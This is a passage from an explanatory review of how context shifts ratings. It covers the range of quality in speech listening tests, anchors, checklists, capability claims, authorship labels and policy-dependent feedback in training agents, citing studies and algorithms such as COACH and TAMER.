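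The narrower range may not be the only reason more differences became significant. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, the original test separated only 2, while the narrowest separated 25. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the increase to the removal of very bad systems, which push the good ones together near the top of the scale. Across the new tests, however, the number of separated pairs rose with the number of ratings per system, and it stayed at 25 when the number of ratings stayed at 384. More ratings make small differences easier to detect, whatever the range. The rise from 2 pairs in the original test to 11 in the test with 93 systems is harder to explain by the number of ratings, because the later test had fewer than half as many per system. The change of listeners could still have contributed to that rise.

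The order of the top 11 systems also changed, and it changed more as the tests narrowed, with the rank correlation with the original scores falling from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooper and Yamagishi found that the two pairs of systems that had differed significantly in the original wide test kept their order. Only systems without a significant difference switched places, so the wide test hadn't measured the order of the best systems well.

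This noise doesn't explain why the correlation kept falling. The original scores are the same in every comparison, and the later tests had more ratings, which should have made them more accurate. Once the crudest systems are gone, listeners may notice different things, such as odd intonation instead of a robotic buzz. If so, narrowing the range changes what a rating measures as well as how people use the scale. But with only 11 systems, chance could explain much of the fall.

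### How much of the standard stays fixed

Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality. In the narrow tests, listeners used the upper part of the scale much more than the lower part, even though they had not heard any of the bad systems. If ratings were completely relative, the worst clip in any session would get a 1 and the best a 5, however good or bad they were.

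This is good evidence against ratings by rank alone, which would use all five scores about equally often, but weaker evidence against ratings by position in the range. Five of the top 11 "systems" were recordings of real people, so most clips may have been near the top of the range, with a few bad ones at the bottom. If so, a listener with no absolute standard would still give mostly high scores, just as the people who usually won close to 21 cents gave Parducci high ratings.

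Tests of a single system provide stronger evidence. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) studied listening tests at Google in which each listener rated clips from only one system. They picked 40 pairs of systems that had been rated separately on the same sentences, and repeated the tests within about a year. If listeners had judged clips only against others in the session, every system would have had about the same average score, apart from differences in how its clips were distributed. Instead, the score gap between the two systems in a pair was fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.84 between the first and second runs. Listeners were therefore using some standard from outside the session.

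Camp and colleagues also found that scores changed by only 0.015 points on average between the two runs, so mean opinion scores can be stable when the clips, the question and the scale stay the same. This makes it less likely that the drops of around a point in the other experiments were random variation between tests.

A standard from outside the session may still be relative. Listeners have heard human speech all their lives, and anyone who has used a satnav or called an automated helpline has also heard synthetic speech. They may compare each clip with those voices as well as with the rest of the session. Similarly, Brown and colleagues found in another experiment that students' satisfaction with their university depended on how they thought it ranked among others, even though most of them had no direct experience of the others. A rater's standard could thus stay the same throughout a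 session and still change over the years as people get used to better systems.

### Old systems beside new ones

Adding better systems to a test can also lower the other systems' scores. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and tested them beside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary, the three older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The better systems had apparently pushed the older ones' scores together at the lower end of the scale.

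The new systems are probably not the only reason for the drop. Le Maguer and colleagues included only the best older systems, which may have raised the bottom of the range as well. The listeners were also different, and people had generally heard much more synthetic speech by 2022 than in 2013. The same three researchers later ran four experiments based on the 2013 contest. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the research centre where two of them work, reports that scores were sensitive to both better and worse systems in the test.

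Changing the mix of systems often shifts their scores more than it changes their ranking. When Cooper and Yamagishi combined systems from many contests in their 2021 test, the new scores correlated at 0.91 or more with the original scores from each contest. But the typical difference between a system's old and new scores was as large as 0.77 points for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, compared with only 0.09 for a group of systems from ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit.

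Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google, is a more dramatic example. Its developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018, close to the score for human speech. Another team reported 4.20 in 2020, and a third reported 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that researchers may have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by comparing Tacotron 2 with better and better systems.

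These three numbers are weak evidence by themselves, because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and rating-scale steps. They also used different versions of Tacotron 2, with different vocoders (the component that produces the final sound), and a worse version would deserve a lower score. The decline is not steady, either. In Cooper and Yamagishi's 2021 test, which included many older and worse systems, a version of Tacotron 2 was among the five best synthetic voices, and its score did not differ significantly from the winner's 4.33.

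### Comparing scores from different tests

Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that mean opinion scores from different papers or listening tests are not meaningfully comparable. Researchers who want to show that their system beats another should put both in the same test instead of quoting the other system's published score. For the same reason, Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, warns against simply merging ratings from separate tests.

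The other systems in a test affect how raters judge a new one. It can look excellent beside a few weak systems and poor beside strong ones. Cooper and Yamagishi recommend a fairly narrow range of quality for researchers who want to tell similar systems apart, but a narrow range can make a small difference look large. A one-point gap between two systems in a narrow test may correspond to a much smaller gap in a wide one.

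Adding fixed examples to the session does not fully solve this problem. In a test format called MUSHRA, listeners rate several versions of the same sound together, including a high-quality reference and a deliberately poor version (the anchor). In earlier work that Cooper and Yamagishi review, scores still depended on the mix of good and bad samples when the anchors stayed the same. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues add that there are no agreed anchors for synthetic speech, so researchers usually run versions of MUSHRA without them, and that these scores are also relative to the other samples in the test. Yasuda and Toda (2024), in *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, prefer direct choices between two samples, partly because this avoids a rating scale, which listeners can use differently depending on the range of samples they hear.

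The problem also affects models that learn to predict ratings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to predict scores from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrow tests without training on any of their ratings. The organisers had trained their standard model on the original test with 187 systems. Its mean squared error for the top 25% of systems was 0.998, so it was typically wrong by about one point on a five-point scale. It ranked the systems better than it predicted their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.745. Some of the error probably arose because the narrow tests had different listeners.

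The best two teams did much better, with errors of 0.047 and 0.073 and rank correlations of 0.94. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) explains that one of these teams built its model specifically for high-quality speech, because raters can give a medium-quality system a low score once the worse systems are gone. Teams could also check their predictions against scores from the test with 93 systems. A reward model trained on absolute ratings faces the same difficulty if those ratings came from sessions with a wide range of quality and developers then use the model to distinguish between several very good answers.

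### Images, translations and text

Range effects also occur in judgments of sights and tastes. Parducci lists experiments on the size of squares, the number of dots in a pattern, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of an actress's facial expressions in photographs. Across ten comparisons, the rating of an item near the middle of the scale differed between contexts by 11% to 42% of the scale's length, and by 19% for the photographs. On a 1-to-5 scale, these differences would be about 0.4 to 1.7 points, and about 0.8 for the photographs. They are similar in size to the drops in the speech tests, although the experimenters had chosen sharply different contexts.

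Raters of AI-generated text often have to weigh several qualities at once, such as accuracy and style. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) studied a simpler case, in which people judged students from one or two exam scores and the experimenters varied the scores of the whole group. In the job interviews described in the previous section, a candidate's rating depended on the average quality of the other candidates as well as on the person just before. This result fits interviewers comparing each candidate with the average at least as well as it fits them stretching their scale to match the range of candidates. It therefore shows that the wider session affects ratings, but not whether the range of quality does.

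The speech results probably apply best to judgments with no obvious right answer, such as how natural a voice sounds or how attractive an image is. Ratings of factual accuracy should be less vulnerable. If the instructions say that an incorrect answer gets a 1, a wrong sum should get a 1 and a correct but dull answer should score higher, whatever else is in the session. The line between "acceptable" and "excellent" can shift more. In a translation, an omitted sentence is a mistake in any session, but whether the wording seems fluent or merely adequate may depend on the other translations.

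Chatbot raters may also take longer to learn the range. A listener in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests heard about 180 short clips, which were all meant to sound like a person. Someone who reads twenty long answers to unrelated questions sees fewer examples, and a poem and a tax explanation are hard to place on a single scale. But a rater who works on one type of prompt for weeks has time to learn what good and bad answers usually look like.

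A thumbs rating has only two values, but a change in the range of quality can still flip it, just as a run of strong answers can. Ordinary users of a chat application may see answers from only one system, which makes their situation closer to that of the listeners at Google. Their range is set by that system's best and worst answers, plus whatever they remember of other chatbots.

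## What raters are told or shown before they rate

A rater can also get a reference point before seeing any outputs. The instructions may include a sample answer with its score or a list of errors to look for, and the screen may show the model's name or the text's author. Developers write the instructions and design the screen, so they can change these reference points more easily than the range of quality in a session. But they need to know how each one shifts ratings, because a number tends to pull ratings toward it, while a good example tends to lower the ratings of other outputs.

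### Numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune, in an experiment that Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Participants watched the wheel stop and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Their estimates were around 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10 and around 45% if it had stopped at 65. A difference of 55 on the wheel therefore moved the estimates by 20 percentage points. This is an assimilation effect, with w at about −0.36 in the equation y = a + q − wR, where R is the number on the wheel.

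The usual explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little, and they may do the same with their own last score. People in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had little idea of the right answer, while someone who has just read a chatbot's reply has more information to judge by. But other researchers have found anchoring in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, where people know their subject and have reasons to be accurate.

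In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) looked for anchoring in ratings of chatbots. They recruited 77 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. Each worker judged 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations, with one reply from each of three chatbots. The workers rated each reply's readability and its coherence with the conversation, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw the reply a person had written and were told that its readability and coherence were both 100. Some workers gave both ratings on one screen, and others gave each on a separate screen.

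| Layout | Anchor | Workers | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | No | 18 | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen | Yes | 22 | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens | No | 18 | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens | Yes | 19 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Workers with the anchor gave higher ratings in both layouts. In the one-screen layout, the anchor raised readability ratings by 18 points and coherence ratings by 10. Workers with the anchor also agreed with each other more in three of the four comparisons, measured by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters agree perfectly.

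Santhanam and colleagues interpret these results as anchoring, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number or the human reply caused them. Another difficulty is that the scale had no fixed unit without the anchor, so one worker might give a decent reply a 10 and another a 100. A worker who learns that the human reply is worth 100 and then gives a chatbot's reply 70 may just be following the instructions.

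The results for fast and slow workers make this more likely. Workers who took less time than average gave similar ratings with and without the anchor (73.5 and 71.2 on one screen, 64.0 and 62.0 on separate screens). Nearly all of the difference came from the few slower workers. On one screen, the seven slower workers without an anchor averaged 39.7, and the eleven with one averaged 72.4. (One of the paper's tables also gives the first group as eleven, but only seven fits the overall average of 58.9.) Santhanam and colleagues conclude that people who take longer are more prone to anchoring. But on a scale without a unit, a few people who happen to prefer small numbers could produce most of the gap.

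The anchor may still be useful. If it gives raters a common unit, their greater agreement is a real improvement, but if it pulls everyone toward 100, they agree more because they share an error. An experimenter could test which is happening by telling some workers that the same human reply is worth 50. If the anchor only sets the unit, their ratings should halve, from about 73 to about 36. If it pulls ratings as strongly as the wheel of fortune did, they should fall by about 18 points, to 55.

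Language models that judge outputs may also see an earlier score, for example when one model keeps revising an answer until another accepts it. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with the attempt number and a "prior score", which was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with the note than without it. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the largest standardised effect (d = −0.71). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest fall in points, also 0.71, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. This may not be the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found. In a few cases examined more closely, including the note mattered much more than the number in it. Since every prior score was a fail, the models may have been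 responding to the earlier failure. A warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect in the one scoring task where the researchers tried it, but it did improve accuracy in a separate test where models sorted a company's data into categories. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score of a reference answer in the prompt as another source of bias.

### Example outputs

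In the MUSHRA listening tests described in the previous section, the anchor is a poor-quality sound instead of a number, and listeners rate each clip from 0 to 100. Lechler and Balić (2025) tested the effect of a better anchor in *MUSHRA-1S*. In their version, listeners rate one system at a time, always beside the same reference and anchor, so a system's score depends less on which other systems are in the study.

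One study tested four speech codecs, which compress speech so it takes less data to send. The anchor was Opus, an established codec, set to 6 kilobits per second in one test and to 9 kilobits per second, which sounds better, in another. With the better anchor, the codecs got lower scores and the gaps between three of them (ESC, Stablecodec and Bigcodec) tended to widen.

Range-frequency theory predicts both changes. Suppose the reference has a quality of 10 and the anchor a quality of 2. A codec of quality 7 is 62.5% of the way up the range, and a codec of quality 8 is 75% of the way up. If the anchor improves to 4, they are at 50% and 66.7%. Both fall, and the gap between them grows from 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. But the gap between Bigcodec and the fourth codec, DAC, shrank, which the theory does not predict. Lechler and Balić suggest that the reference sounded so much better than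 both that listeners paid less attention to the difference between them.

They could not explain why Stablecodec scored below ESC with the worse anchor but above it with the better one. Stablecodec scored below ESC again when they repeated the tests of those two codecs with the worse anchor. That anchor's flaws might have made Stablecodec's more noticeable, but Stablecodec also scored below ESC in ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, where listeners had no anchor beside each clip. If an anchor can change the order of two systems, correcting the scale will not remove its effect.

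The name given to an example can also affect ratings. For *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, which adds new ratings to an open dataset of audio quality, Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of eight students who had never taken a MUSHRA test. Both groups practised on the same recordings, some of which sounded muffled because they had no frequencies above 3.5 or 7 kHz. The instructor called the muffled recordings "anchors" in one group but never used the word in the other.

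Some test trials compared several degrees of muffling, and others compared sounds with a different kind of distortion. The two muffled versions were in every trial, but they stood out as anchors only when the other sounds had a different distortion. In those trials, the students who had learned the word rated the two versions over 10 points lower than they did in the muffling trials. The students who had not learned it rated them about the same in both kinds of trial.

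Since both groups heard the same sounds in the same combinations, the range of quality can't explain the difference between them. Dick and colleagues think the first group used the bottom of the scale for the anchors and placed everything else above them. These students were still as good at identifying the reference, and rated the other sounds as consistently, so they probably used the scale differently rather than heard the sounds differently. With only eight people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 26 experienced listeners in the dataset did not show the effect, perhaps because they had taken many such tests.

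AI developers could easily cause a similar shift. If their guidelines show a sample answer and call it a "typical bad response", raters may give a 1 to any similar answer, even one they would otherwise have given a 2 or a 3. Calling it "an answer that scored 2" would avoid the word "bad", but the number could also influence their ratings.

### Checklists

Some developers ask raters to look for specific errors before they give an overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how this affects the score. The 900 texts in the study included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and came from four language models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer, and then rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group gave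 only the overall rating.

In the group that had checked for errors first, the overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that the checklist brought certain qualities to mind and so gave them more influence on the score. The average scores hardly changed. Falcon 40B, the best-rated model without the checklist, fell from 3.79 to 3.66, while MPT 30B went from 3.76 to 3.77 and took first place. The human texts fell from 3.62 to 3.50, and from third place to last. MPT had fewer errors than Falcon in most categories, so giving errors more weight would favour it, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

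The higher correlations are not strong evidence of priming either. The researchers compared the checklist group's scores with errors that the same people had marked. The other group marked no errors, so the researchers compared its scores with the checklist group's marks. A rater who misses a factual mistake will neither mark it nor lower the score for it, so the correlation would be higher when the same people do both, even if the checklist had no influence. Raters who dislike a text may also look harder for faults, so their opinion of the text can affect which errors they mark. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed raters answers to the wrong question. Raters marked these answers as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question. A better test would compare both groups' scores with errors that a third group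 had marked.

If priming does occur, it differs from anchoring in that the checklist changes how much each quality counts, which is closer to what health researchers call reprioritization. The checklist does not supply a value for R, because it gives the rater no level of quality to compare an output with. A developer who cares about accuracy might prefer the scores of people who had looked for errors, because raters without the checklist lowered the overall score much more for a refusal than for a factual error. But the developer should not compare those scores with older ones from raters who had no checklist.

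### Claims about capability

People often have expectations of an AI system before they use it, which may come from advertising, a friend's recommendation or, for someone training an agent, beliefs about what the agent can do. According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1980, people compare a product with what they expected and are pleased if it does better and disappointed if it does worse. In the equation, the expected quality is R and w is positive, so overselling a product should lower its rating.

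The theory also predicts that people revise their expectations as they gain experience. If two people start with different expectations of the same product, their opinions should grow closer as they use it and eventually match.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on chatbots in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before using the model, participants saw a page with its supposed name and release year, scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with other models in the family. The page described the true model for a third of participants (the "matched" group), a better model for another third ("oversold") and a worse one for the rest ("undersold"). Someone in the oversold group might have read about GPT-5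 and then used GPT-3.5.

Participants then did three tasks with the model. They recreated a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was, from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 7.

The descriptions clearly affected ratings before anyone had used the models. The oversold group rated usefulness and ease of use 4.21 on average, and the undersold group rated them 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, which narrowed the gap on both measures but did not fully close it.

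The groups did not have equally good models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in a family, and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If people noticed the difference in quality, this would have narrowed the gap even if the descriptions had kept their full influence. The gap that remained is therefore stronger evidence of a lasting effect than it seems. Morabito and colleagues found that opinions changed more when the description was further from the truth, even after they controlled for the model's strength.

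It is harder to say how much of the effect lasts, because the main text gives the size of the gap before the tasks but not after them. A supporter of the theory could also argue that three tasks are too few, and that the gap would close after a month of use. Still, the experiment counts against a simple contrast effect. Oversold participants lowered their opinions of their models, as the theory predicts, but not below the undersold group's. Their final ratings look more like assimilation, with a negative w.

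The descriptions did not measurably affect the quality of the final images, messages and phrases, which GPT-5 scored. People with stronger models did better whatever they had read. The descriptions did change how people worked, most clearly in the task with the initials. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their entries stayed closer to the model's wording, while undersold participants wrote longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas. This task came last and was the most open-ended, and either fact could explain why the difference was greatest there.

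Morabito and colleagues also asked why people's opinions changed. Opinions rose more among people who said the model had met or exceeded their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, had almost no relationship with the change, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11. But the expectations answer and the change in opinion partly measure the same thing, because someone who says a model fell short of their expectations is likely to rate it lower than they did at the start. GPT-5's scores were also noisy, which can hide a real relationship. They correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

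From these results, the researchers conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. They extend the conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but their experiment does not support this for Arena, the best-known one, where visitors learn the names of the two chatbots only after they vote. An advertisement can't help a chatbot that voters don't recognise, though some voters may recognise one from its style. Morabito and colleagues' participants believed they knew which model they were using, and gave an overall impression of it instead of choosing between two answers. The researchers say that the benefit of hiding names is an open question, but they would need an experiment with blind votes to show that expectations have a large effect on the rankings.

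Their conclusion is more plausible for ratings inside a product. Users of a chat application usually know which company made it, and they may have just read that it has a new flagship model. They could give more thumbs-up ratings after the announcement even if the answers were no better. However, the experiment didn't measure ratings of single answers, and a user who just got a wrong recipe may care little about the announcement. A company could measure the effect by giving some users the new model without telling them.

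### Authorship labels

A label that says who wrote a text can also change its rating. Haverals and Martin (2026) studied this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same short story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the stories in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. 556 people read pairs of stories and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

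In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on more ordinary writing. Crowdworkers made 16,200 choices between human and AI texts in three tasks: rewriting Wikipedia introductions, summarising news articles and arguing for a position. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the AI text.

| Task | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels | Difference between correct and swapped |
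|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style | 47.8 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Rewriting | 35.2 | 51.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| Summaries | 39.2 | 55.0 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 36.3 | 51.1 | 68.4 | 32.1 |

When the texts had no labels, people slightly preferred the AI ones, but in every task they favoured whichever text was labelled as human. Haverals and Martin's labels named Queneau as well as GPT-4, so some of their participants may have deferred to a famous author. Fame can't explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose labels only said "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". The effects Zhu and colleagues found were more than twice as large, perhaps because Queneau's experiments gave readers more obvious differences to judge.

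Readers may expect less of a text if they think a machine wrote it, so the label could be another reference point. But if w is positive, low expectations should raise the AI text's rating, because the text is more likely to exceed them. The results could instead mean that w is negative, so that readers' judgments move toward their low expectations. Or readers may be prejudiced against the source and mark down a machine's work however good they expect it to be. In the equation, prejudice would lower the constant a for texts with an AI label and would not involve R.

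An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by raising people's expectations without changing the source. If readers learn that an AI system has won prizes for its fiction, assimilation should raise their ratings of its work, whereas prejudice should leave the ratings unchanged. Haverals and Martin tried a version of this with language models as the judges. In their main experiment, labels had a larger effect on 13 models (34.3 percentage points) than on people. The effect was about the same size when the labels attributed one text to "an award-winning AI" and the other to "a human". This suggests something more like a fixed penalty for AI authorship in the models' judgments, but the researchers did not repeat the test with people.

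One of the literary exercises was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it had the human label. The numbers are too small to show that the human label hurt it, but there is no sign that the label helped, as it should have if people applied a fixed penalty to AI in every exercise. People may rely less on labels when they can check a text against a clear rule. If so, labels would be less of a problem for ratings of code or arithmetic than for ratings of style.

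The evidence does not settle whether the label affects human raters through expectations or prejudice. Morabito and colleagues' results show that expectations can matter when everyone knows the source is an AI system, but they do not rule out that prejudice matters too.

These labels probably don't directly affect most preference data, because raters usually compare two AI outputs, and a fixed penalty would apply to both and cancel out. The risk is greater when developers compare a model's answers with those of human experts and tell the raters which is which. Even without labels, raters may reward an answer because they think it sounds human. They would often be wrong, since Zhu and colleagues' crowdworkers mistook the AI text for the human text 43% to 50% of the time.

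## Judging a system against its own past behaviour

People who train an AI agent may praise an action in a poor learner and criticise the same action in a good one. Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback because it depends on both the action and the agent's current policy (its usual way of acting). Here, the reference point R in the equation y = a + q − wR is the system's own earlier behaviour.

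Most of the evidence comes from agents that learn live from one person. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe this set-up in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, where the trainer watches the agent act and responds to its decisions straight away. Trainers in several early studies gave less feedback as training went on. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that these trainers may have expected more as the agent improved, but may also just have been tired. They therefore looked for cases where some people punished an action that others rewarded, which tiredness would not explain.

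### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square. The dog had to get there as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green, "alright" dogs avoided it but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Before training began, participants learned which kind of dog they had and saw examples of all three.

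After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Negative values meant punishments such as scolding, up to a mild electric shock, positive values meant praise and treats, and zero meant doing nothing. Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers had programmed all the trips in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. The table shows how participants responded to the first step of the third trip, a step that was the same in every group.

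| First two trips | Third trip | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from both others, and its mean was 28.1 points higher than that of the group whose dog had been steadily "alright", a gap of more than a quarter of the scale. The same share of a 1-to-5 scale would be 1.1 points, about as much as some speech systems' scores fell when researchers removed the weaker systems from a listening test.

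The reference point is less clear. Participants knew about the dog's past both from watching it and from the description, and the experiment did not separate the two. Someone who had only heard that the dog was "bad" might have rewarded the detour anyway. The experiment also does not show that it mattered whose past it was. Participants had judged the first two trips just before the detour, and two bad trips by a different dog might have had the same effect.

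The results for the "good" group don't fit a simple contrast effect. If people compare a step with what the dog did before, a dog that used to be good should get the harshest feedback, but its average feedback was slightly milder than the steady dog's. The difference was not significant, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed. People with the steady dog may have been losing patience after punishing the detour twice, while people with the good dog may have been lenient about a first lapse.

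A bigger difficulty is that feedback meant to teach differs from a rating of quality. A trainer can know that the detour is mediocre and still reward it because the dog used to walk through the green and has just learned to avoid it. If MacGlashan and colleagues had asked how good the route was, all three groups might have given the same answer.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for this reading. It considers an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the garden path towards the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as a message learns the route, but one that only wants biscuits learns to walk back and forth on the path forever, because that earns more than going inside. In three sets of experiments, people tended to give feedback that could be exploited in this way, as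 if they expected the learner to work out what they meant. The +9.8 may likewise have meant "yes, this way" rather than "this is a good route". In that case, w could be large for people's feedback but zero for their opinion of the route.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

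Here s is the agent's situation and a is an action, not the constant in the rating equation. Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. V is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent picks each action. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. The advantage has the same form as y = a + q − wR, with Q as the quality, V as the reference point, a weight w of 1 and a constant of zero.

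Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions worth 0, 4 and 10 points. The table shows its progress from beginner to expert.

| Stage | How often it picks the 0, 4 and 10-point actions | V | Advantage of the 0-point action | Advantage of the 4-point action | Advantage of the 10-point action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Intermediate | 20%, 70%, 10% | 3.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 | +6.2 |
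| Expert | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.4 | −9.4 | −5.4 | +0.6 |

A beginner gets clear praise for the 4-point action and an expert gets sharp criticism for it, although it is worth 4 points throughout. Praise for the best action shrinks from 9.6 to 0.6, and would reach zero if the agent always chose it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that both patterns follow from the formula in general. They add that professional animal trainers learn to follow the same patterns on purpose, praising an animal less as it masters a behaviour, and rewarding a rough attempt at first but punishing it once the animal can do better.

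The formula fits the dog experiment only in part. It correctly predicts a reward for the dog that had improved and a punishment for the one that had got worse. But when a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero, yet these dogs got −18.3. Participants may have compared the dog's route with the one they wanted it to learn as well as with its past routes. They may also have expected it to improve after two rounds of punishment. Either way, people seem to keep some fixed standard even when the learner's history affects their feedback.

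### COACH and the problem of unlearning

MacGlashan and colleagues also designed an algorithm that uses such feedback directly, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate component that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead:

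change in the policy's parameters = learning rate × feedback × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage, the average update increases the agent's expected reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

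The same is true if the feedback equals Q, because V is the same for every action in a given situation and subtracting it does not change the average update. COACH can therefore learn from a trainer whose standard changes, even without information about that standard.

The guarantee is limited because a trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it from what the agent does. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that, because COACH does not discount later rewards, it can settle on a poor policy if trainers give other kinds of feedback, such as a plain "right" or "wrong". They propose a variant and prove that it converges for these kinds of feedback as well as for the advantage.

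An earlier algorithm, TAMER, assumes that each piece of feedback is a sample of a fixed reward. It estimates that reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward.

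Suppose the algorithm's estimate was 8 for staying and 5 for moving. A reward of 1 for staying is far lower than expected. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway towards the new value, staying drops to 4.5 and moving becomes the better option, even though the trainer meant that staying was still right. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

The three-action example has the same problem. The beginner got +3.6 for the 4-point action, and the expert got +0.6 for the 10-point action. An algorithm that treats both numbers as samples of one fixed reward will rank the worse action higher. Feedback from any single stage ranks the actions correctly, so the mistake arises only when the algorithm combines feedback from different stages, as happens when developers pool stored preference data.

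How often this matters depends on the algorithm and the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues ran simulations in a small grid, with feedback calculated from the advantage function, and COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve within 100 attempts in 29% of runs, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, was still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14%. But TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback only marked correct actions, and Q-learning did well with advantage feedback in a grid that Shah and colleagues tested. A formula supplied the feedback, so these simulations show what happens if people follow the advantage function but are not evidence that people do follow it.

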